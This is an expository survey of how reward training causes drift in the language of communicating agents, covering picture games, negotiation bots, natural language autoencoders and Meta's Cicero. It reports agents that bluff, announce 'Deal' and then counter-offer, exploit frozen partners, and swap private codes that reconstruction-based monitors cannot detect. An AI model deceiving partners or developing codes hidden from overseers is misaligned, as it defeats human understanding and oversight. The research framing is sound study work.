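Reranking resists drift because the reward never changes the network that writes the sentences. A message can also be chosen only if it is among the 20 samples, so its probability after reranking is at most 20 times its probability in a single draw. The reranked speaker's KL divergence from the captioner's samples is therefore at most ln 20, about 3.0 nats, whatever the reward. Nonsense that the captioner would write once in a billion draws can appear, on average, at most once in 50 million messages. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a limit for rare messages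 with very large rewards.

Reranking limits the speaker to captions that the captioner samples. A helpful caption with a probability of 1% has only an 18% chance of appearing among 20 samples, and each message requires generating all 20. Lazaridou and colleagues expect reranking to work poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, whose samples may have little to do with the situation.

Some semantic drift can also remain, because a reranker can repeatedly select a mistake that the captioner makes only occasionally. The product of experts without the caption probability sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree".

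### When speaker and listener adapt to each other

To see what drift remained when every message was fluent and true, Lazaridou and colleagues had the product-of-experts reranker choose among human captions of the target. They also let more of the two agents' networks change during training.

| Parts that learn, besides the listener's text network | Trained partner | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 88% | 92% |
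| Reranker and the speaker's vision network | 92% | 90% |
| Reranker and both vision networks | 96% | 88% |

As more parts adapted, the trained partner did better while people did slightly worse. The "Mike has a hat" message, which was true of both pictures, comes from this experiment. Freezing the captioner doesn't prevent this drift, because the speaker can still change which true sentence it chooses and the listener can still change how it interprets that sentence.

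One solution is to stop the listener from learning. Lazaridou and colleagues trained a listener on human captions that distinguished the two pictures, then froze it and used it to reward the speakers. With the frozen listener, human success rose from 69% to 75% for fine-tuning with a KL penalty and from 81% to 86% for the product of experts without the caption probability. It hardly changed for the noisy channel, at 87%, and fell from 71% to 68% for multi-task training with the low caption weight.

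But a speaker can also learn to exploit a frozen listener's mistakes. Before the product-of-experts speaker was trained with this listener's score as its reward, the listener and people were both right 81% of the time. After training, the listener was right 93% of the time and people 86%, so the listener's score overestimated how well people understood the speaker.

Frozen listeners can still be useful. *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) fine-tuned a captioner to help an off-the-shelf image-retrieval model find the target image. The resulting captions helped people pick out the target more than human-written captions did. They also became more plainly descriptive, presumably because the retrieval model had been trained on ordinary text and was frozen, so the two models could not develop a shared code.

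*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) uses a much larger speaker and listener. The speaker receives an activation instead of a picture. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a language model's internal state at one point in a text. The speaker describes it in English, and the listener tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. In later runs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both models on summaries written by Claude before starting the game, and they also used a KL penalty. The descriptions stayed readable, but some contained false details, such as a king who was not in the original text.

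Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that the reconstruction score cannot show whether such descriptions keep their ordinary meanings. If the speaker consistently replaces each text with another and the listener reverses the replacement before reading, every reconstruction stays the same. This extends the swapped code of the two-button game to any language.

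Denamganaï tested for private codes by replacing the trained listener with one from a different pair. The replacement did no worse for a pair built on Qwen2.5-7B, but for a pair built on Gemma-3-12B, the original listener had an advantage on some tests. Neither pair's descriptions gave a language-model judge much help in telling a true account of a conversation from one with a detail or two changed. On a scale where 0% is the judge's score with unrelated evidence and 100% is a perfect score, it scored 12% with the Qwen descriptions, about 25% with the Gemma ones, and 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. Descriptions can therefore be in ordinary English, with no private code, and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

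### Many tasks for one executor

Jacob and colleagues tried to stop meanings from shifting by changing the tasks. In their two-button game, an executor that obeys 60% of the time and an instructor that picks the right message 30% of the time end up with the swapped code. A second game has the opposite rule, blue for the triangle and red for the square. It has its own instructor, which starts with the same habits, but shares the executor with the first game.

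The correct answers are reversed in the second game, so the second instructor's habits make it right 70% of the time. Initially, the first game pushes the executor away from English exactly as hard as the second pushes it towards English, so the executor does not change. Both instructors can still improve, and they do so by using English, because the executor obeys more often than not. Both games then push the executor towards English. Jacob and colleagues prove that this always happens if the executor starts out obeying more than half the time and the two instructors start out the same. The two pushes cancel exactly only because the games are mirror images, which real tasks rarely are.

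They then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train soldiers and attack an enemy base. An instructor network chooses commands such as "attack with dragon", and an executor network controls the units. Both first learned from 5,392 games played by people. The instructor could choose only from the 500 most common human commands, which prevented grammatical drift but still allowed the meanings of the commands to change.

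During reward training, some executors played one version of the game and others played three. Each type of soldier's strengths varied between versions, and each version had its own instructor. Afterwards, Jacob and colleagues paired the executors with the original instructor, which had only imitated people and so used words as people do.

| Executor trained on | Total training games | Wins with its own instructor | Wins with the original instructor |
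|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 45,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions | 135,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

Learning three versions of the game helped a lot when the amount of training on each version was held equal. When the total number of games was held equal, it lowered performance by about 10 points with the executor's own instructor and raised it by only 1.5 points with the original instructor and by 2 to 4 points with instructors from unfamiliar versions. Still, the executor trained on one version for 45,000 games was much stronger with its own partner and lost that advantage with the others, which suggests that part of its skill depended on private meanings.

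Jacob and colleagues tested this more directly by ordering a particular type of unit and checking which type the executor produced. They added up the probabilities of producing the wrong type across all the types they ordered. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version and 1.98 for the one trained on three. The comparison has no baseline from before reward training, so some of these errors may already have been present then.

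The errors also suggest why the variety helps. "Swordman" shifted towards "spearman" more than other words did because spearmen were slightly stronger in the original game, so an executor that misread the order won more often. Changing the soldiers' strengths makes that mistake less reliably helpful. Training on more versions would give little protection if the same misreading helped in all of them.

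### Several partners

Another approach is to give an agent several partners, on the theory that a private code is less useful if it has to work with all of them. In *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog*, Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues (2018) took bots that had learned from human dialogues and trained them to ask and answer questions about a picture that only the answerer could see. They compared one questioner and one answerer, one questioner and three answerers, and three questioners and one answerer.

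Sixty-one people ranked the dialogues from 1 (best) to 4 for relevance, grammar and coherence. The single pair of bots averaged between 3.6 and 3.8 on every measure. The bots with several partners averaged between 1.8 and 2.4, about the same as bots trained only on human dialogue. The bots with several partners were also about as good as the single pair at identifying the picture.

Each of the three partners played only about a third of the games and so had less time to drift, which weakens the comparison. The judges rated the dialogues without having to use them to find a picture. The results are good evidence that the language stayed grammatical and relevant, but weaker evidence that a person could have acted on it.

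### Fluency scores and human listeners

In Lazaridou and colleagues' experiments, people did not understand the most fluent speakers best. Raising the caption weight in multi-task training improved fluency from −18.1 to −10.7, but human success stayed at about 70%. People did 8 points better with the noisy channel than with the original captioner, even though the noisy channel was less fluent.

Subtracting fluency from fit gives a rough estimate of how specific a message is to its picture. The two rerankers that people understood best had the highest values, about 1.4, compared with 0.9 for the captioner. This ranking excludes fine-tuning without a penalty, whose text was too garbled for the comparison to mean much. Multi-task training with the low caption weight had a value of −1.6, so its messages were less probable for the target than for pictures in general. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty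 scored 1.0, slightly above the captioner, but people did 9 points worse with it. Neither fluency nor fit takes the other picture into account, so neither can detect when a message is true of both pictures.

Human listeners also sometimes need less than a full sentence. Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, trained Molmo, a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, to describe an object in a photograph. A listener model predicted where a person would look after each word, and Molmo's rewards depended on whether the predicted gaze reached the object. The average description shrank from 15.4 words to 4.0, while human listeners' success rate rose from 75.2% to 80.0%. Speakers trained with listener models that did not predict gaze reached success rates of up to 86%, but their descriptions averaged up to 24.4 words. Four words are seldom a full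 sentence, so a measure based on ordinary prose could count this improvement as structural drift.

Picking the right picture is also an incomplete test of meaning. Someone who reads the false description "the tent is in the tree" will still choose correctly if only one picture has a tent, but will be misled about where the tent is.

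## Negotiation agents

Negotiators have conflicting goals, unlike the players in the translation and picture games, who share one. Their messages are also commitments, because a person who reads "you can have the hat" expects to get the hat. An agent that writes perfect English can therefore still fail its partner by claiming a different share from the one it agreed to.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

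*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced the game that Facebook's negotiation bots played. Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to divide them by exchanging messages. Each player knows what the items are worth to them but not what they are worth to the other player. The items total 10 points for each player, but their individual values differ between players, and the two can never both score 10. When one player declares the conversation finished, each privately enters the division they believe they agreed on. Both score zero if the entries conflict or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

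In one game, an agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. Its human opponent valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The agent held out for the book and the hat and scored 10, while the person took the balls and scored 6.

People recruited online played 5,808 such games and reached agreement in 80% of them. Lewis and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict the words of these conversations and the final division. This agent wrote fluently but compromised too readily. They then had it play 4,086 simulated games for points and trained it with policy-gradient updates, which gave more credit to words near the end of a conversation.

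Two measures kept the agent close to English. First, it practised against a frozen copy of the imitation network, because Lewis and colleagues had found that updating both agents led them away from human language. Like the frozen listeners in the picture games, this partner could not learn a private code. Second, the agent received one supervised update on human dialogues after every four updates on the reward.

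Lewis and colleagues also had some agents look ahead using *rollouts*. Before each turn, the agent samples ten messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the message with the highest expected score. Like reranking in the picture games, this changes which message the agent sends without changing the network that writes it.

### Stronger against a bot than against people

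Reinforcement learning raised test perplexity from 5.47 to 5.86, which made a typical human message of 7.6 words about 40% less probable under the agent. Test perplexity measures how well the agent predicts human messages, not how readable its own messages are. An agent that wrote as before in 59% of its turns and produced gibberish in the rest would have had about the same perplexity.

The real agent did nothing like that. Few of the people who played against the agents seemed to realise they were playing a machine. The increase may reflect different bargaining decisions instead of worse English, as Lewis and colleagues note, and the figure alone can't show which.

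The table gives the average points each agent won.

| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Against people, agreed games only | Games with people that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 67.3% |
| Imitation + rollouts | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning + rollouts | 8.3 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 57.2% |

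Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average score by 1.7 points against the imitation agent but lowered it by 0.4 against people. Lewis and colleagues claim that their reward-trained agents outperform imitation when negotiating with people, which is true if only completed deals are counted. The best of these agents also outscored its human partners on average, by 4.6 points to 4.2. But it earned no more per game than the imitation agent did, because so many people walked away without a deal. The imitation network with rollouts added had the highest average against people, although it was never trained on the reward.

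Much of this gap comes from training against a frozen partner. The agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked on the imitation network because it eventually accepted, but people often preferred to score nothing. People may also have had little reason to accept a lower score, since players in the original data collection earned a bonus only for a maximum score. Still, the agents all faced human players under the same conditions, so the drop from 76.5% to 57.2% comes from differences in the agents' behavior. Freezing the partner prevents a shared code, but an agent can still learn tactics that work only on that partner.

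### "Deal", followed by a counter-offer

The agent with both reinforcement learning and rollouts sometimes began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then proposed a different division, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from the human dialogues, where messages that begin with agreement usually end the conversation. The agent's simulations therefore predict that the partner will accept whatever follows "Deal".

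Perplexity is a poor guard against an agent that says "Deal" and then makes a counter-offer. "Deal" is one of the most common openings in the data, and the counter-offer is a normal sentence too. The failure is close to functional drift, since the agent announces an agreement and then acts as if there were none. In a later study, Yarats and Lewis found this behaviour only in agents that used rollouts. The mistake therefore lies in how the agent selects messages, and freezing the model that writes them does not prevent it.

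The agents also learned to bluff, sometimes showing interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it. The words in these messages keep their ordinary meaning, since a bluff works only if the partner believes it. Lewis and colleagues expected such messages to be improbable under the imitation model, because the people in the data were mostly honest, but the rewards were enough to make bluffing worthwhile.

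### The bots that "invented a language"

Early versions of these agents prompted a news story that spread around the world in July 2017. The messages printed in the press looked strange. In the transcript in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), one bot writes "balls have zero to me to me to me" and keeps repeating "to me", while the other replies "you i everything else". The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language", and other reports suggested that the researchers had become frightened.

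Mike Lewis gave the fact-checking site Snopes a much less dramatic account. He said that in some initial experiments, the team had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal and not for using good English. After thousands of conversations, the agents were using words in ways that people would not. The team stopped those experiments, added established techniques to keep the agents to English, and continued the project. Lewis told Fast Co. Design, in a remark repeated by The Independent, that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

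Facebook's announcement of the research supports Lewis. Published on 14 June, a month before the story took off, it described the frozen partner and the training on humanlike language, and said their purpose was to prevent the algorithm "from developing its own language". The Register was sceptical of the panic but attributed the strange text to a software bug. Lewis's account is the better explanation, because the agents did what their reward encouraged.

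It is less clear whether the bots had a language at all. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Dhruv Batra, another member of the team, said in 2017 that an agent might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. These readings are plausible, but the 2017 paper mentions the divergence in only one sentence and reports no test of what the messages meant. Some of the repetition could equally have been accidental, like the padding in the translation agents' messages.

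A similar episode occurred in February 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, appeared to ask for private channels. Kahn points out that these models' weights were no longer changing, so no reward was reshaping their language as they posted. They were probably imitating science fiction and online forums, and perhaps coverage of the 2017 bots.

### Planning a message before writing it

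The original agent uses the same parameters to choose an offer and to word it, so rewarding a good offer also changes the wording. Yarats and Lewis (2017) separated the two in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*. Their agent first picks one of 50 message plans and then writes a sentence to carry it out. Reinforcement learning changes only the part that picks the plan.

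The plans are numbered categories that the system learns from human dialogues. It groups messages by the reply and likely deal they lead to, not by their wording. "I would like the hat and 1 book" can share a plan with an offer to give up the other book and both balls, because the two propose the same division. The network that writes the sentence receives the plan and the conversation so far but not the values of the items, so anything it writes about the agent's wishes has to come from those two inputs.

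Yarats and Lewis had people play 1,415 games against these agents, against word-by-word agents like the original, or against other people, and rate their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Player | Points against people | Language rating |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word, imitation | 5.30 | 3.56 |
| Word by word, reinforcement learning | 6.01 | 3.52 |
| Word by word, rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 |
| Plans, imitation | 5.42 | 3.68 |
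| Plans, reinforcement learning | 6.26 | 3.60 |
| Plans, rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 |
| Another person | 6.64 | 3.85 |

At every stage, the agents with plans scored higher and wrote better than those without. Reinforcement learning lowered the ratings only slightly, by 0.08 with plans and 0.04 without. The paper gives no margins of error for the ratings, so the ratings are not evidence that plans protect language better during reinforcement learning.

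Other measures support this more clearly. When reinforcement learning updated all the parameters, high rewards came with high perplexity, whereas updating only the choice of plan raised the reward while perplexity stayed low. The agent with plans also repeated a message in only 1% of conversations, compared with 12% for an agent trained on all its parameters with supervised replay. But plans did not make the sentences more truthful or consistent. In 1,000 games, the imitation agent with plans contradicted itself within a message 23 times, for example by asking for the hat and then offering to give it away, compared with 11 times for a similar agent without plans. The agent with plans also wrote many more new sentences, which may explain the difference.

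### Dialogue acts and borrowed sentences

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, used categories that a person can read. Their agent has three parts:

1. A parser uses hand-written rules to reduce each message to a *dialogue act*, so "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150).
2. A manager chooses the next act from fewer than ten types, such as greeting, asking a question, proposing and agreeing, and picks a price where one is needed.
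3. A generator looks for sentences that people wrote in similar situations to perform the same act, chooses one, and inserts the new price.

Reinforcement learning trains only the manager. Since every sentence is borrowed from a person, the reward cannot damage its grammar.

He and colleagues tested the design on Deal or No Deal and on a new task, haggling over goods advertised on Craigslist, for which they collected 6,682 human conversations. They trained separate agents to maximise the agent's own gain, the fairness of the deal or the length of the conversation. For comparison, they trained word-by-word agents on the same three rewards, with a frozen partner but no supervised replay. After chatting with an agent, people rated from 1 to 5 whether their partner had shown reasonable human behaviour.

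| Partner | Human-likeness, Craigslist | Human-likeness, Deal or No Deal | Agreement, Craigslist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.3 | 4.6 | 91% |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 3.8 | 75% |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 3.2 | 84% |
| Own gain, words | 1.7 | 1.7 | 31% |
| Own gain, acts | 2.8 | 2.8 | 22% |
| Fairness, words | 1.8 | 3.2 | 75% |
| Fairness, acts | 3.0 | 3.5 | 68% |
| Length, words | 1.9 | 1.6 | 85% |
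| Length, acts | 3.0 | 2.5 | 40% |

On Craigslist, the word-by-word agents collapsed into a few stock phrases. Three sentences made up everything that two of the three agents wrote, and 82% of what the third wrote. The agent rewarded for its own gain almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then named its target price. This helps separate the two anchors that Lewis and colleagues had combined, since a frozen partner alone did not keep the language varied or natural. However, these agents mostly repeated themselves rather than developing a new code.

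The agents that used dialogue acts kept most of their human-likeness, but the one trained for its own gain reached agreement in only 22% of Craigslist conversations, compared with 84% for the same design before reward training. It had learned to name a price and refuse to change it. The cause was again the practice partner, which imitated people and usually gave in after a few refusals. The human-likeness rating also covers general behaviour, so part of the remaining drop may reflect annoyance with a stubborn partner rather than with its English.

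He and colleagues obtained better results by adding rules to the imitation agent, such as meeting the other side halfway when making a counter-offer. This version scored 3.6 for human-likeness on Craigslist and 4.2 on Deal or No Deal, the highest of any agent on both tasks, and reached agreement in 75% and 72% of conversations respectively. Such rules are easy to write when the strategy consists of readable acts, but a short list of acts leaves out much of what people say. For example, the act "inform" does not include the answer to the partner's question, so the generator has to find a suitable answer by comparing the conversation with old ones.

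### Learned actions and a perplexity budget

In *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019) let the system learn its own set of actions, as Yarats and Lewis had, but made the set much larger. One version describes each message with several variables that each take one of a fixed number of values. Three variables with ten values each would distinguish 1,000 actions. An encoder network reads the conversation and chooses the action, and a decoder network turns the action into words. Reward updates change only the encoder.

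The design also makes learning easier. A conversation of ten turns with ten words each involves 100 choices if the agent is trained word by word, but only ten if each turn is a single action, so the algorithm has fewer choices to consider when working out which ones led to the final score. Zhao and colleagues report that their agents outperformed agents trained word by word, without producing incomprehensible text, both in Deal or No Deal and in MultiWoz, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which an assistant supplies information. In MultiWoz, they improved on the best previous result by 18.2 percentage points.

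Freezing the decoder keeps the text fluent only for actions that the decoder has learned to express. The decoder is usually trained on actions inferred from the finished message, but later it receives actions that the encoder produced without seeing any message. Zhao and colleagues found it crucial to remove this mismatch by training the decoder on the encoder's own actions. They also found that discrete actions worked better than continuous ones. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can push continuous values outside the range the decoder was trained on.

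To compare agents, they plotted the best reward available within a limit on perplexity. If a training run produces checkpoints i with reward Rᵢ and perplexity pᵢ, the curve at a limit x is

$$y(x) = \max_{i:\,p_i < x} R_i$$

Of the first two agents of Lewis and colleagues, only the imitation agent, which scored 5.4 points against a copy of itself, would meet a perplexity limit of 5.5. A limit of 6 would also allow the reward-trained agent, which scored 7.1. Reporting the best reward within each limit is more informative than reporting the highest reward alone, and Yarats and Lewis had used almost the same plot. But the perplexity is that of human text under the agent, so the curve can miss bad sentences that the agent has learned to produce, as well as every case where it says "Deal" when there is no deal.

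### Large models that learn from their best games

Small networks trained on a few thousand dialogues have learned little English. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, returned to Deal or No Deal with GPT-3.5, a large chat model from OpenAI. Their main experiments used no human dialogues, frozen partner or divergence penalty. The model played against itself and both sides changed during training, a setup that had led models away from English in 2017.

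In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the conversations in which a player scored above the average. They repeated this for up to ten rounds. The method, called *filtered behaviour cloning*, resembles the filtering of human attempts in the discussion of divergence limits, but uses the model's own games instead of human text.

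Liao and colleagues varied what counted as success. If a player's own items are worth X and the other player's are worth Y, the player's reward is

$$R = X + \lambda Y$$

With λ = 0, each player cares only about their own points, as in the original game, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With λ = 1, the game is cooperative, since both players earn the combined total. With λ = −1, it is strictly competitive, and every point for one player is a loss for the other. Sixty people also played a total of 1,175 games with models trained on the semi-competitive and cooperative objectives.

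| | Semi-competitive, before → after | Cooperative, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Points against a copy of itself | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Points with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement with a copy of itself | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

People could still use the language, and scores rose in games with people as well as in self-play. GPT-4 checked whether each message or proposal misstated an item's value, asked for items that did not exist or contradicted what the players had agreed. This check directly tests for a mismatch between words and actions, which perplexity cannot do. The share of messages and proposals with such errors fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive game and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative one. On a sample of 100 messages, GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 92% of the time.

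These gains are less impressive than they look because GPT-3.5 could rarely finish a game before training. Most of the improvement came from following the rules and reaching a valid agreement. Among completed games with people in the semi-competitive setting, scores did not rise with further rounds of self-play. Without this training, GPT-4 already averaged 4.3 points in semi-competitive self-play. Training GPT-3.5 on 300 of the human games collected by Lewis and colleagues brought it to 4.8 points with people, about the same as ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after that raised the score to 5.7.

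Conversations in the semi-competitive game became shorter and used fewer different words. In the cooperative game they grew much longer, and people sometimes didn't read all of the long messages, which led to mismatched proposals. Scores in cooperative games with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round. Liao and colleagues measured length, vocabulary and consistency, but did not ask people to rate the writing.

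Under strict competition, the model learned to enter the other player's share of a deal instead of its own. Suppose the players have three books, two hats and a ball, and agree that the first player gets the books. The first should enter "three books" and the second "two hats and a ball", but a model playing first enters "two hats and a ball". When two copies of the model play each other, both make this swap, so the entries still add up to the whole collection and the game accepts the deal. When a person enters their own share, the model enters the same items and the entries conflict. In early tests with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal, even though the model's agreement rate with copies of itself had improved.

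This is the same swapped code as in the two-button game, but in a large model whose messages people can read easily. It is also a clear case of functional drift, since the agents' final action reverses what they said about who gets the books. Liao and colleagues attribute the habit to a shortage of good examples. Few early games under this objective earned a positive score, so they also kept games that had merely ended in agreement, and the model picked up the habit from a few successful games with inverted proposals. Filtering games by outcome cannot remove such a habit when both copies of the model share it.

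Liao and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the other two objectives did not have the same effect. Ten rounds may be too few for a pair to adapt closely to each other, better language models may be less susceptible to the harm, or a model trained on text from many people may behave like a whole population of partners. Their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Buyers and sellers in 2026

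More recent work has turned from books and hats to prices. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) studies reward-trained sellers of different sizes, while Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer. Their buyer is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and it practised on 802 real products from Amazon without any supervised training on human negotiations. If B is its secret budget, C the seller's secret cost and P the final price, the reward for a deal is

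$$R = \frac{B-P}{|B-C|}$$

With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75 points. Walking away earns zero, and breaking the required format or offering more than the budget loses one point.

The seller is the same model without the extra training, and it stays frozen, as in the 2017 study. A buyer can exploit a frozen seller by confusing it into an impossible discount, so Liu and colleagues added a program that checks each of the seller's replies and intercepts any that would accept less than the item cost.

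The buyer first learned to open with very low offers. Many negotiations then ended in deadlock, until it learned to support its low offers with persuasion. It captured more of the available savings than models over ten times its size. Its skill also carried over to stronger sellers it had not met in training and to sellers instructed to be hostile. This is some evidence that the buyer had not developed a private code, which should fail with a new partner, though the new partners were also language models.

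Liu and colleagues tracked only economic measures during training, such as the opening offer, the share of savings won and the rate of agreement. None of these shows whether the prose stayed natural. In each turn, the buyer writes private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal action such as "[BUY] $35". The reward formula uses only the final price, so the buyer earns no reward for a message that matches its action or for reasoning that a person can follow.

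*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a similar balance in its reward, which has to cover both how well an agent follows the protocol and how good a deal it gets. A format rule like this protects one important part of readability, since a person can always see which price the agent has formally offered, but it doesn't constrain the sentences around that price.

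## Diplomacy and Among Us: agents that talk in groups

An agent that bargains in a group, rather than with one partner, may tell different players different things. If several players are copies of the same model, they may also develop a code that nobody else in the game understands. In Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, the reward shapes the moves but never updates the network that writes the messages. By contrast, a group of agents built at Stanford to play Among Us learn what to say from the reward.

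### Cicero plans its moves and then words them

In Diplomacy, seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders at the same time. A player can order a unit to support someone else's attack, so much of the bargaining is about who will support whom, though players can break any promise they make.

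Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, had reason to keep their agent's moves humanlike, as well as its messages. An earlier program that learned purely by self-play was superhuman in two-player versions of the game but did badly with several human players, even when nobody could send messages, because it had learned a style that human allies did not expect. But programs trained only to imitate people at chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they imitate, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022).

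Cicero's planner combines imitation with the search for good moves, using a method called piKL. It assumes that each player i chooses a policy over moves to maximise

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,p_i)$$

Here u is the result player i can expect when the others follow their policies π₋ᵢ, and p is the *anchor policy*, a network trained to predict human moves from the board and the conversation. The planner starts with a guess about everyone's moves. It then works out Q(a), the value of each move a to player i against the other players' current policies, and computes

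$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_i(a)\,e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda}$$

Cicero averages the result with its earlier guesses and repeats the process. The formula is the same as the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied to moves instead of messages. Suppose an ally has promised support, and people who write such a message keep their word 80% of the time and attack the other 20%. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to the ally, the formula predicts an attack about 40% of the time at λ = 0.1 and almost always at λ = 0.01. Cicero therefore weighs what people usually do after such a message against what the sender would gain by doing something else, without a separate step for deciding whether the message is a lie.

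Cicero chooses its own move by a different rule. It takes the move with the highest u + λ log p, where u is the move's value and p is the probability that a person would make it after the same conversation. The λ log p term is a likelihood reward, but λ is only 0.003, so Cicero prefers a move that people would make a thousand times less often than another if its value is about 0.02 higher. The conversation includes Cicero's own promises, so this term only weakly favors keeping them.

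### Labelling messages with intents

The network that writes the messages has 2.7 billion parameters. Bakhtin and colleagues trained it on 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. Besides the board and the conversation, the network also receives an *intent*, which is a set of planned moves for the sender and the recipient. During play, the planner supplies the intent, using Cicero's planned moves and a plausible move by the recipient that would help Cicero.

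Records of human games don't include the players' intents, and their later moves are a poor substitute, because a player may have lied or changed plans after writing. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another model to predict moves from conversations that seemed truthful. They showed this model each conversation only up to the message being labelled and added an invented agreement at the end. On a small test, the resulting labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

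Experts then rated messages written for 126 game situations, before any filtering.

| Information given to the dialogue model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with Cicero's plan | High quality | Perplexity of human messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

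The share of messages that did not fit the plan fell from 24% to 7%, while perplexity fell by only 4%. A developer who tracked only perplexity would hardly have noticed the improvement.

Cicero then discards any message that fails any of several filters. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones, together caught 83% of the nonsense in a test. Another filter removes messages that make the intended moves seem less likely. It caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan but discarded 24% of all messages. A third estimates how the other players would respond and drops messages that would lower Cicero's expected score, for example by warning a neighbour of an attack. In 62% of comparisons, experts preferred the messages that passed this filter to the ones it rejected. The game's rewards influence what Cicero says through this filter, but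 only by selecting among messages, as with reranking in the picture games.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know they were playing against a program. It averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for the people, and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. No message during the games suggested that anyone had recognised it as a machine. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its own plans, and suspect the five-minute negotiation periods helped hide such mistakes.

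### Honest but unpersuasive

Cicero can't learn better ways to persuade people because the reward never trains its dialogue model. Its intents also cover only moves, so the planner can't make the dialogue model ask a question, explain a decision or build a long-term relationship.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured the drawbacks of this in 24 games that mixed people with copies of Cicero. Before each negotiation, the people recorded the moves they planned to make. A program then extracted promises and suggestions from the messages and compared them with the final orders. A message counted as persuasive if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People also marked incoming messages they believed were lies.

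| Sender | Messages to people with a broken commitment | Messages that people took for lies | Success rate when trying to persuade people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| People | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its messages matched its actions at least as well as human players' did, yet those players suspected it of lying twice as often as they did other people and were half as likely to follow its suggestions as other people's. Part of the distrust may come from the players knowing that bots were taking part and becoming good at spotting them. The players were also bad at spotting lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, the senders had marked only five as lies.

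The figures for broken commitments are less certain. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, and it could not detect a broken promise of a general alliance. The rates are also per message, not per promise, so Cicero could have a lower rate because it promised less. Some broken commitments may not have been lies either. Cicero revises its plan every time it sends or receives a message. A promise can therefore be true when Cicero makes it and false by the end of the turn, which is functional drift that occurs without any training on the messages.

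Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which all seven players were copies of Cicero and only three could send messages. In some games, these three sent random messages taken from old games. Full conversation gave no clear advantage over random messages. The best condition, which let through only messages about moves, gained 0.2 supply centres, well within the margin of error, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero's strength therefore seems to come mostly from its planning, at least against copies of itself. Its design preserved fluency and most of the meaning with little loss of points, but the same design might not work in a task that an agent can win only by talking well.

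### Training the speaker in Among Us

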